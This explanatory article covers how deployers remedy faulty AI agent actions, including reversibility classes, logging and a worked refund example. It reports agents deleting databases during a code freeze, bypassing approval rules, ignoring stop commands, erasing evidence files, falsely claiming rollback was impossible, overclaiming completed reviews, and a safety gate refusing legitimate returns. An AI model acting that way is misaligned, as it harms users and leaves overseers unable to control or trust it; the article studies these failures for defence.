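# Remedies for a faulty action by an AI agent: correction, re-execution and full reversal

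## What are correction, re-execution and full reversal?

Correction, re-execution and full reversal are three remedies for a faulty action by an AI agent. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for people by operating other software, for example to issue refunds, change customer records, send messages or delete files. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from other computer systems in two ways. An agent interacts directly with the world, for example with a flight-booking site, whereas a chatbot interacts only with its user. An agent can also adapt to instructions that leave much unsaid, unlike traditional software. An agent's mistakes therefore have effects outside the conversation, and some happen without any malfunction, because the agent filled a gap in its instructions differently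 from how its user would have. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for its use.

An agent acts by calling tools, which are services that accept structured requests. A payment system, for example, might take an order number and an amount. Many tool calls, such as a search for an order, only read information and leave nothing to remedy. An *action* is a tool call that changes something outside the agent, and it includes all the effects of that call, even those nobody asked for. Cancelling an order may change its status in the database, release the stock, trigger an automatic email and free a delivery slot that another customer then books. Setting the status back to "active" reverses only the first of these effects.

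### The record and the world

An agent's *record* is the history it accumulates as it works, made up of its instructions, its tool calls and their results. The *world* is the state that its actions have left in databases, files and accounts. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) builds a theory of agent execution on the difference between the two. An operator can always cut the record back to an earlier point, because it is data, but can only partly roll back the world, to an extent that depends on which actions the agent took. Even a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment.

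Deleting an error from the record therefore does not undo it, and may cause another. If the record no longer shows a refund and the customer's request is still open, the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists duplicated actions after a restart among the known failures. It also explains that payments, messages and deletions often cannot be literally undone because the agent does not own the systems they affect. Conversely, if the deployer restores the database but leaves the record unchanged, the agent may keep working from statements that are now false, a risk that *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out. A remedy has to change the world and then update the record to match.

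The record often contains no sign that anything went wrong. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collects 129 errors that agents made in simulated environments and reports that an agent's own mistake usually produces no clear signal. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message because the software did exactly what the agent requested.

### The three remedies

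*Partial correction* changes only the wrong part of the result. *Supervised re-execution* repeats the action or the whole task while a person or an independent check approves its steps. *Full reversal* aims to remove all the effects of the action through restoration, compensation or both. The *residue* is whatever remains of the faulty action after the remedy.

*Restoration* puts back the exact earlier state from a saved copy or a version history. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it: a full record of the earlier state must exist; whoever restores that state must already have the power to write it back without another person's help; and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can provide the full record without meeting the other two conditions. For example, it may show what a balance used to be without giving anyone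 the right to reset it.

*Compensation* is a further action that offsets an effect without erasing it, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz formalized the idea for databases in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990). Other transactions may have used a transaction's results before someone tries to undo it. Compensation leaves this dependent work intact and reverses the meaning of the original transaction instead of restoring old data. It guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would have existed without the transaction. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on software design, gives the example of a bank transfer made in error. Reversing it restores the balance but leaves both the mistaken transfer and the correcting one on the statement.

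The residue left by a reversal may be trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a database program, and then deleted it, an empty internal table stayed behind. Most deployers would hardly consider that damage, but the database was not exactly as it had been before, and somebody would have to decide whether it was close enough.

### A refund of £480

Consider an invented shop whose agent should refund a customer £48 for a returned item. The agent refunds £480, changes the shop's ledger to match and emails the customer a confirmation. Payment, ledger and email now all agree, so a check that compares them with one another finds nothing. Only the original order shows that the amount is ten times too high. If the shop manages to get money back from the customer, the remedies work out like this:

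| Remedy | What the shop does | Refund the customer ends up with | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correction | Recovers £432, changes the ledger to £48, emails a correction | £48 | Two transfers on the bank statement; a wrong email that the customer has read |
| Supervised re-execution alone | Issues a new refund of £48 after an employee approves the amount | £528 | The whole first refund, with its ledger entry and its email |
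| Full reversal | Recovers £480, restores the ledger, emails a retraction | £0 | Two transfers, two emails and a customer to whom the shop still owes £48 |
| Full reversal, then supervised re-execution | Recovers £480, restores the ledger, then refunds £48 with approval | £48 | Three transfers and up to three emails |

Re-execution alone makes this case worse, because the second run leaves the effects of the first in place. It is useful after a reversal or when the first attempt had no effect. Full reversal alone takes back too much, because the customer was entitled to part of the money. Partial correction leaves the customer with the right amount and causes the least disturbance.

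The three effects of the refund also differ in how far the shop can undo them. The ledger belongs to the shop, so it can restore the old entry. It should not do so by loading last night's backup if colleagues have booked sales this morning, because the backup would erase those bookings. The bookings are *later work*, meaning legitimate changes that people or systems made after the faulty action.

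The payment has reached an outsider, so the shop can only compensate for it, and the compensation may fail. Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that a bank may be unable to reverse a credit once the account owner has withdrawn the money, and it then has to pursue the debt or overdraw the account. An effect's *reversal window* is the time during which someone can still undo it. For the payment, that window may close when the customer spends the money.

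The literature is divided on the email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat content that an agent deliberately delivers to outsiders as unrecoverable, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the readers still know what they read. Each view seems right for a different email. The shop's confirmation did harm by stating a false figure, which a second email can correct. If it had gone to a stranger and included the customer's name and purchases, a second email would not help. An action is *partly reversible* when someone can restore or compensate for some of its effects but not others, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that deployers identify such actions before an agent runs.

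### Kinds of fault

The remedy depends largely on the kind of fault. When an agent enters a *wrong value*, such as a wrong amount, the rest of the action is usually right, including the customer, the order and the purpose. Partial correction is the natural remedy in this case.

If the refund goes to the wrong person or account, the deployer has to reverse it and issue it again to the right one. Adjusting the amount would not help, because none of the money should have gone to the wrong recipient.

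An *unwanted extra action* calls for reversal without re-execution. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen, charging about $31 to his card. The paper classifies this as a "boundary violation", a broad category that covers 261 of the incidents and also includes agents that reached information their users did not know they could reach.

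A *correct action without authority* is harder to place. Suppose that £48 was the right refund, but the shop's rules require a manager's approval for anything above £40. Taking the money back and sending it again would put the customer through two more transfers for no gain, so a manager can review the refund and let it stand. That approval does not authorise the original action retroactively, and Dokme and colleagues apply the same rule to later requests when they judge agents. The agent still broke the shop's rule, and the deployer still has to find out how it was able to. Approval after the fact does not help when the unauthorised action also did damage. In an incident that Wang and colleagues include, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working with an engineer's high-level permissions. Two people were supposed to approve any change to live systems, but Kiro got around this rule and caused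 an outage of about 13 hours in a cloud service in mainland China.

In an *unfinished action*, some steps took effect and others did not. For example, the money has been sent but the ledger doesn't show the payment. The deployer can complete the missing steps or reverse the finished ones, but if the agent repeats the whole action, it pays twice. The problem is harder to resolve when the payment system acts but its confirmation never arrives. Someone then has to check the account itself, because the record doesn't show whether the money moved.

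Some faults are of more than one kind. Of the 54 errors that Dokme and colleagues took from AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 26 had several effects. For such errors, a deployer may need a different remedy for each effect.

### Why prevention is not enough

Deployers try to prevent faulty actions with permissions, approval steps and tests, but some faults get through because nothing looks wrong at the time. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that installs a routine update from a vendor's official server. Attackers have taken over the server and signed a malicious update with a stolen certificate, so every step appears safe to the agent. The machine becomes part of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that attackers use against other targets.

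Wang and colleagues found that an agent can skip approval steps, that these steps can be missing for the one operation that matters, and that approvers can start approving everything. They also describe an incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

The agent deleted the backups along with the database, so the same case also supports prevention. Whether anyone can undo an action depends on what the action left intact. Wang and colleagues count 42 incidents in which the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain meaningful redress. Public incident collections are too uneven to turn that number into a rate, but these incidents show that people can't count on a remedy always being available. Chan and colleagues worry that if reversal were easy, developers and users would have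 less reason to supervise their agents, and whoever runs the reversal system would bear the consequences of their lapses.

A remedy is itself an action and can go wrong. For the infected computer, Li and colleagues list responses ranging from disconnecting the network to wiping the disk and reinstalling everything, and they include new harms among the factors to weigh when choosing one. Restoration can cause damage that is hard to see afterwards. In Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, deleting the agent's table could also delete a row that someone else had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have missed the loss.

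Compensation can fail partway through, so Microsoft advises software designers in its *compensating transaction* guide to have the system record its progress and resume from the point of failure. Having an agent make the repair adds further risks. Dokme and colleagues saw some corrections damage data that should have stayed as it was, and agents later undid other corrections. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports agents that carried on after a flawed restoration as though it had succeeded. One acted as if a font menu were still open when a terminal window covered the screen. In the shop, an agent told to recover £432 could take it from another customer's account, and the deployer would then have two faulty actions to remedy.

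## What should a deployer do before choosing a remedy?

Before starting repairs, a deployer should stop the agent, confirm that it has stopped, and withdraw its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to other systems. Otherwise, the agent may still be making the same mistake while repairs are under way. The deployer should then pause any process that would use the faulty result, and preserve logs and saved copies, because repairs may erase the evidence of what the agent did. It can reliably list the effects of the action and search the agent's other actions for the same fault only after taking these steps. Throughout, someone has to watch for approaching deadlines for reversing the action.

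Many of the cases below come from the taxonomy of human-agent interaction failures that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. They searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents by product name, "agentic" tag and words in the title. They removed duplicates and checked the remaining 950 candidates against the linked news reports. After excluding cases such as those where the system was not an agent or had caused no failure, they developed 12 failure modes from the remaining 695 incidents. Two authors coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes).

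The counts use a broad definition of an agent. In 453 incidents a person took part at each step, often in conversation with a chatbot, and only 242 involved systems that worked on their own between points of human involvement. The search also missed some cases, since 23 of 280 records sampled from outside its results qualified. This is another reason not to read the counts as rates.

### Stopping the agent

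Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent running on the OpenClaw software delete emails from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop but could not halt it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that a stop must rely on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. It also describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to the owner's and then gave the owner's agent orders. The agent obeyed him, erasing its files, handing over its administrator rights and shutting down. The deployer should therefore decide beforehand who may use the stop control, and the control has to verify who is using it.

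The deployer should confirm that the agent has stopped by checking the systems it was changing. An Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians in error while staff tried to stop it. In such a case, staff have to watch the dispatch system until no new orders appear. They then have to deal with the orders sent in the meantime, because stopping the bot does not recall technicians already on the road.

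Ending one process can also leave others running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the observation that when an agent has delegated work to sub-agents, stopping it may require intervening on each of them. The paper proposes a system in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents, so the cut-off does not depend entirely on the agent's cooperation. Withdrawing credentials also protects against a scheduler that later restarts the agent.

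The shop need not withdraw all of the agent's access. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a company security system that can revoke some or all of an agent's or employee's access, which in some cases only the security team can restore. If the shop knows which tool is at fault, it could reasonably block refunds and still let the agent look up orders. Otherwise, full withdrawal is safer, although it may cut the agent off between a payment and the ledger entry. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, says containment should preserve legitimate work in progress. Employees also need their own credentials, or the shop will be unable to reverse the payment once it locks the agent out.

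The next step is to pause dependent processes, which in the shop might be an email queue, a nightly export to the accountants and a second agent that reorders stock. A pause usually causes little disruption and leaves the choice of remedy open. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends freezing queues and blocking outbound traffic when a deployer suspects a compromise. A queue may contain instructions that nobody has noticed. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker used a trading agent's dashboard to queue a transfer, and nobody noticed it until 55.5 ETH, about $106,200 in cryptocurrency, had left the wallet.

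### Preserving logs and saved copies

The deployer should copy the evidence before anyone attempts a repair, because both the agent and the repair can destroy it. *SoK* lists logs, conversation history, the documents the agent retrieved, and snapshots of its memory and of the isolated environment it ran in.

The current state of the files is a poor substitute for independent logs of what happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file could take the place of a normal software module and run hidden code, which left a marker file. In one trial GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, deleted the marker, and in another it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. Only independent file-system logs preserved evidence that the code had run.

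Saved copies need the same protection. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Wang and colleagues report that recovery attempts largely failed. A deployer should therefore check that a usable copy exists, move it to storage that the agent's credentials can't access, and suspend any routine that deletes old backups.

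### Listing the effects

The list should cover everything the action changed, including effects on people unconnected with the task. One agent in the taxonomy removed another member from a gym's waitlist while testing what it could do in the booking system. When asked to undo this, it said it could not restore the member's place. That member had never dealt with the agent or its user, so had no obvious way to report the loss.

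The agent's own summary is a weak basis for listing the actions a deployer may need to undo. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of real coding sessions. In the 5,115 sessions where the two could be matched, a report covered on average 9.4% of the agent's tool calls. The figure is low partly because a typical session had 59 calls and a typical report made four claims. The count also includes calls that only read information, which a deployer does not need to undo. A more worrying finding is that reports drifted towards the agent's original plan as its actions departed from it, and faulty actions may well be among those departures. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command.

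*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports it checked. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, the most common problem was overstated success. Both analyses drew on the same collection of coding sessions, so they are not independent evidence, and neither covers agents that handle refunds or bookings. Still, they give a deployer good reason to start with the log and the affected systems, and to use the agent's summary only for leads.

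The same fault may also have occurred elsewhere. If the agent misplaced a decimal point in one refund, the shop should check its other refunds, starting with those the agent made under the same instructions. An agent from Lovable, a website-building service, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. According to Wang and colleagues, more than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Repairing only the application where someone first noticed the fault would have left the flaw in the others.

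An agent given this search may skip records without saying so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though a single line unique to a file was enough to count as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. A deployer that uses an agent for the search should check the log to see which records the agent opened.

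The shop should record the deadline for undoing each effect on the list. It may have only a few minutes to cancel a queued email, and it can use last week's backup only until the next one overwrites it. If a deadline is close, the shop should act before the list is complete, preferably with a step that keeps its options open, such as holding the email or asking the bank to delay the payment.

### The Replit database deletion

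In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds software from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. He already had reason to distrust the agent's statements. On 17 July, according to TechTarget, he complained that it had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

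After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. In a post on 19 July, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed all versions of the database, but "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) differs slightly from his account, describing the recovery as manual. It adds that Lemkin thought the agent had either fabricated the answer or not known about the recovery options. In either case, the deployer's next step is to check with the service that holds the data.

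Lemkin could have quickly checked whether a rollback would cover the database. The Stack quotes Replit's introductory documentation, which described a rollback that included database changes. According to the documentation, a rollback also discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint (a saved earlier state), along with the conversation with the agent. Anyone using it would therefore need to copy the conversation and find out what later work would be lost before rolling back.

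Some published accounts repeated the agent's false statement even after the recovery. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also states that Lemkin could not roll back, although it reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

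Errors of this kind also occur outside Replit. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported problems, counts 204 cases in which an agent misrepresented its tools or capabilities and 679 in which it misrepresented what it had done.

### What a usable log contains

A log can show that an action took place and still be of little help in undoing it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. For the shop's £480 refund, a usable entry would contain the following:

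| Field | Example | Use in a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:42:07 on 3 March | Separates the action from later work and shows how much of a reversal window is left |
| Identifiers | Order, payment and agent session numbers | Locate the exact payment and the agent's other actions in that session |
| Inputs | Refund £480 to the original card | Show that the agent, and not the payment system, supplied the wrong amount |
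| Outputs | "Accepted", with the bank's reference | Show that the payment system accepted the refund and give the bank something to trace |
| Prior values | Ledger showed £0 refunded | Supply the state that restoration has to put back |
| Authority | Customer's request; no manager's approval | Shows whether the agent was allowed to act |

Waghmare and Sufi require prior values for restoration, but ordinary logs often lack them because they may record only what the agent did. The system has to capture these values when the agent acts. *Always-On Agents* explains that audit and rollback both fail if the system does not record where an action came from and what would be needed to recover from it. Later reconstruction recovers little. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text to identify which agent wrote which part. After they removed all agent identifiers,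 the method's attribution accuracy was only 21.51% to 24.45%. It also cannot supply information that nobody recorded.

The log should also cover attempts that did not succeed. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes a design that writes a log entry before each call, after it and whenever an error occurs. If a call has a first entry but no later one, the deployer can see that its outcome is unknown. Logging before the call can also help the deployer stop an agent. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. An earlier entry could have triggered an alert, though it would not have blocked the export.

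Someone other than the agent has to keep the log. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, agents wrote in three final reports that the hidden code had not run, while independent records showed 2, 6 and 19 executions. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, adds that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. A common protection is to sign the entries and store in each one a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes can be detected. Speed is a weak argument against keeping such records, because in a test cited by Nian and colleagues, software that checked each call and kept them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model response takes 1 to 30 seconds.

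*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log may contain personal data and access tokens, which make it a valuable target, and suggests redacting sensitive inputs. But redaction can remove information that a remedy needs. For example, a shop cannot recover money from an account if it has redacted the account number. The paper also suggests encrypting selected fields and limiting who may read them, which keeps the information available.

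*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logging between the companies involved. Developers build the logging, deployers adapt it to their use and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps the logs consistent across them. For example, if another company's agent makes the shop's payments, the shop and that company need to log the same payment number, or nobody will be able to match the faulty refund to the request that caused it.

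## How can one tell whether an action can be undone?

To tell whether an action can be undone, a deployer has to determine for each effect whether someone can restore the earlier state, compensate for the change, or do neither. The tool's name is not enough to determine this. Researchers have tried to do so before an agent acts, either by classifying tool calls or by searching for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one.

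### Conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no contact with outsiders. Any one of them can fail while the other two are met.

The record can come from a version history or a copy made before the call. It must cover everything the action changed, which is easy to misjudge. In one of the paper's tests with Git, a program that tracks versions of code, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge.

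Whether an action can be undone depends partly on who has the authority to undo it. An agent that may close customer accounts but not reopen them cannot restore an account it has closed, even if a manager could do so in seconds. A deployer assessing reversibility therefore has to decide whose authority to consider.

The longer a faulty action stands, the more likely it is to affect outsiders. If a shop's website shows a wrong price for one minute at night and nobody loads the page, the shop can fully undo the error by restoring the old price. After an hour, three customers may have ordered at the wrong price, and the shop would still have to deal with their orders after changing it back.

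### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | When it applies | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions for restoration hold | Committing a change to a private code repository | Act, then notify |
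| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an equivalent state that the deployer accepts, at a limited and knowable cost | Creating a database table, which someone can delete again | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
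| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The software that accompanies the paper draws fewer distinctions than this policy. By default it requires approval for classes R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to the deployer's existing rules. Unless the deployer configures it to refuse R4 calls, it prompts an approver about publishing a customer's address just as it does about cancelling a booking for a small fee.

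The software gives each tool the class of its broadest effect and treats any tool it does not recognise as R4. Rules can then lower the class for narrowly defined inputs. A database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, does not qualify for a lower class on that basis alone, because it may call a function that changes something. A deployer can also lower a class to R1 by arranging to save the earlier state. The deployer must declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep the copy, and the software must receive confirmation of the copy before the call goes ahead. Saving a file does not lower the class of a payment that the same call triggers, and no saved copy can lower the class of a disclosure.

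A class describes recovery on the assumption that the call does what the agent requested. It does not measure how serious a mistake would be. A harmless thank-you email to a customer falls in R4, while a £50,000 stock order that the shop can cancel for £20 falls in R2. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want deployers to check severity and authorisation separately.

*Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, distinguishes reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions. It counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible, as do Zhai and colleagues. Under the R classes, however, a payment could still be compensable if the sender had a dependable way to get the money back at a known cost.

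Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If the shop's agent can look up orders, edit the ledger, issue refunds and send emails, its ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. They conclude that, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × n actions in a run of n will have unavoidable costs if the user changes the request. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that looks up fifty orders for every refund would take far fewer such actions than this minimum, so the ratio is better suited to comparing sets of tools than to predicting costs.

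### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools outside R0, which can all change something, 57% are in R4, the irreversible class. These figures count tools, not uses, so they do not show how often agents take irreversible actions. The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote and checked with the help of AI.

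In the Model Context Protocol, a server can attach four hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside entities. A tool without hints counts as the riskiest kind on all four. Software should not trust the hints unless it trusts the server, since a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). None of the hints indicates whether an action can be undone. Sending an email, for example, destroys nothing, but the sender usually cannot take it back.

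Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes to compare them with their registry. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that deals with outsiders became R4. Tools that change only internal data became R3 if the hint marked them as destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools the researchers could check this way, 118 came out in a different class from the one in the registry. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33. No combination of hints leads to R2, the class for compensable tools, so all 13 such tools in the comparison necessarily differed.

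If a deployer required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, relying on the hints instead of the registry would add approval prompts for 41 tools and remove them for 20. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry carried a read-only hint.

In a separate review of 150 of the registry's labels, Sufi rated 148 tools and left two Stripe tools unrated because there was too little evidence of how they worked. Of his ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. He confirmed 58 of the 68 R0 and R4 labels, but only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between them, including just one of the 31 R1 labels. Judgements seem to be least stable in deciding between restoration, compensation and outside help, where a deployer needs them most.

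Neither comparison measures accuracy, because neither checks a label against what happens when someone tries to undo the action. The hint comparison sets one unverified description against another. The reviewer co-authored the paper and, for 139 of his ratings, approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. Some suggestions were wrong. For example, the system rated a browser search tool as having no effect and overlooked its option to write the results to a file. Other differences came from unsettled questions of scope, such as whether to count the chance that an outsider sees the change. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool. These tools made up a third of the sample but only 9% of the registry, so the 50.7% match rate does not describe the registry as a whole.

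The paper also reports that its software gave the expected class in all 738 checks of its rules. The expected answers came from the same rules, so this result shows only that the software follows the rules.

### Closing a browser tab

Trying to undo an action gives better evidence than rating how reversible it is. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether a draft could be recovered after its browser tab was closed. They built five versions of a web form that stored the text in different ways, entered two drafts in each, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. They repeated every case once and got the same results.

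| How the page kept the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, no saving | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Temporary storage for the browser session | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Local storage, saved at every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
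| Local storage, saved after the first edit only | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In every row, the agent takes the same action, closing a tab. When the page saved every change, the user could repair any damage by opening it again. When the tab held unsaved work in a rich-text editor, the user could recover nothing, whether by reopening the closed tab or by typing in the address. For a plain text box, recovery depended on the browser and on which of these two methods the user tried.

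Whether a draft could be recovered also depended on the browser profile. When the researchers restarted Chromium or Firefox with a new, isolated profile, even text saved at every change was gone, because the new profile could not access the old one's storage. A deployer that runs its agent's browser in temporary profiles could lose drafts that an ordinary user would recover.

The registry classifies closing a tab as R3, while the reviewer classified it as R4. Both labels are too strict for the page that saves at every change, and R3 may be too lenient for the unsaved rich-text editor. The test shows that a deployer cannot rely on a label for "close tab" without testing recovery on its own pages and browsers. It did not cover drafts stored on a server or pages that require a login, so it does not show how often real websites lose drafts. The researchers also automated Safari differently from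 the other browsers, so the test cannot establish that the browsers themselves caused the differences.

### Searching for a way back before the call

A gate can also look for a specific way to undo each call before allowing it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to assemble a sequence of calls that would undo the agent's call, and blocks the call if it cannot find a good enough sequence.

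A person first has to describe by hand how each tool's effects relate to other tools. Each description carries a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for the author's confidence in it. POLAR uses five kinds of relation:

| Relation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the effect | Switching a setting on and off | *w* |
| The tool can undo its own effect while a condition holds | Changing the baggage on the same reservation | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
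| A further call offsets the effect at a loss | Changing a flight back and paying the price difference | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The effect reaches someone outside | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

When the agent proposes a change, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls already carried out. It then goes through the proposed calls from last to first, looks for a way to undo each one and checks the necessary conditions. The resulting sequence of undo steps gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a compensating step with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.20, it would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the call.

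The version that Kang and colleagues tested cannot confirm that the proposed sequence of undoing calls would work, because it does not simulate the state after the call or run the undoing calls. A mistake in the handwritten descriptions can also let an irreversible call through.

POLAR was tested on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company and scores agents on whether they complete the task. For six mostly small models, 150 runs were attempted in each setting with POLAR and 150 without. Average scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Retail scores fell for five of the six models, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213. Many runs for two of the models ended in technical errors,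 and the averages exclude those runs.

The retail losses probably come from refusing legitimate requests. The retail calls that POLAR blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are often entitled to but which POLAR treats as effects on the outside world, with a score of zero. Such a gate scores the type of call and not the amount, so it would presumably stop the shop's correct refund of £48 as readily as the wrong one of £480.

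It is also unclear how much the search contributed to the airline gains. The airline descriptions contained no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted one model to exact inverses, POLAR refused nearly every change. The average score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when exact, conditional and compensating undos were all allowed. Each version had its own baseline runs and the margins of error overlapped, so this is not evidence that refusing everything was better. But the gains may have come from refusals in general, which raise the score whenever the right outcome is to change nothing. Kang and colleagues did not label the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so they could not say how much harm POLAR prevented.

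### The £480 refund, effect by effect

The shop's mistaken refund changed the ledger, paid the customer and sent a confirmation email. Each effect has a different answer.

The *ledger entry* is restorable. The shop's log contains the earlier value, employees can write it back, and at first nobody outside the shop has seen the wrong figure. If the shop exports its ledger to an outside accounting firm overnight, it can still correct its own entry the next day, but somebody also has to correct the accountants' copy.

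Whether the *payment* can be undone depends on the processor. According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, a merchant can cancel a refund only within a very short window, and card refunds only from the Dashboard, the website where merchants manage payments. An agent that issued a card refund through Stripe's programming interface cannot cancel it the same way, so an employee has to do it before the window closes. After that, the merchant has to charge the customer again, for example by sending a payment link, which the customer may ignore.

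Checkout.com, another processor, does not let merchants cancel refunds. According to its help page *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, the company may be able to reverse a refund after it has cleared if the merchant supplies the payment number, date and amount. Otherwise, the merchant can charge the same card again after telling the customer. How easily a refund can be undone can therefore depend on which company handled it.

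Whether the payment counts as compensable depends on how sure the shop can be of getting £432 back. Waghmare and Sufi require a limited and knowable cost for R2, and point out that having a refund or delete function does not by itself show that all the consequences are limited. If recovery depends on the customer's goodwill, R3 is the safer label.

The payment processor may also prevent the mistake. Stripe's *Create a refund* limits a refund to the part of the original charge not yet refunded. The agent's £480 refund would therefore have failed on a £48 order, but could have succeeded if the customer had paid at least £480, say for a large order from which they returned one item.

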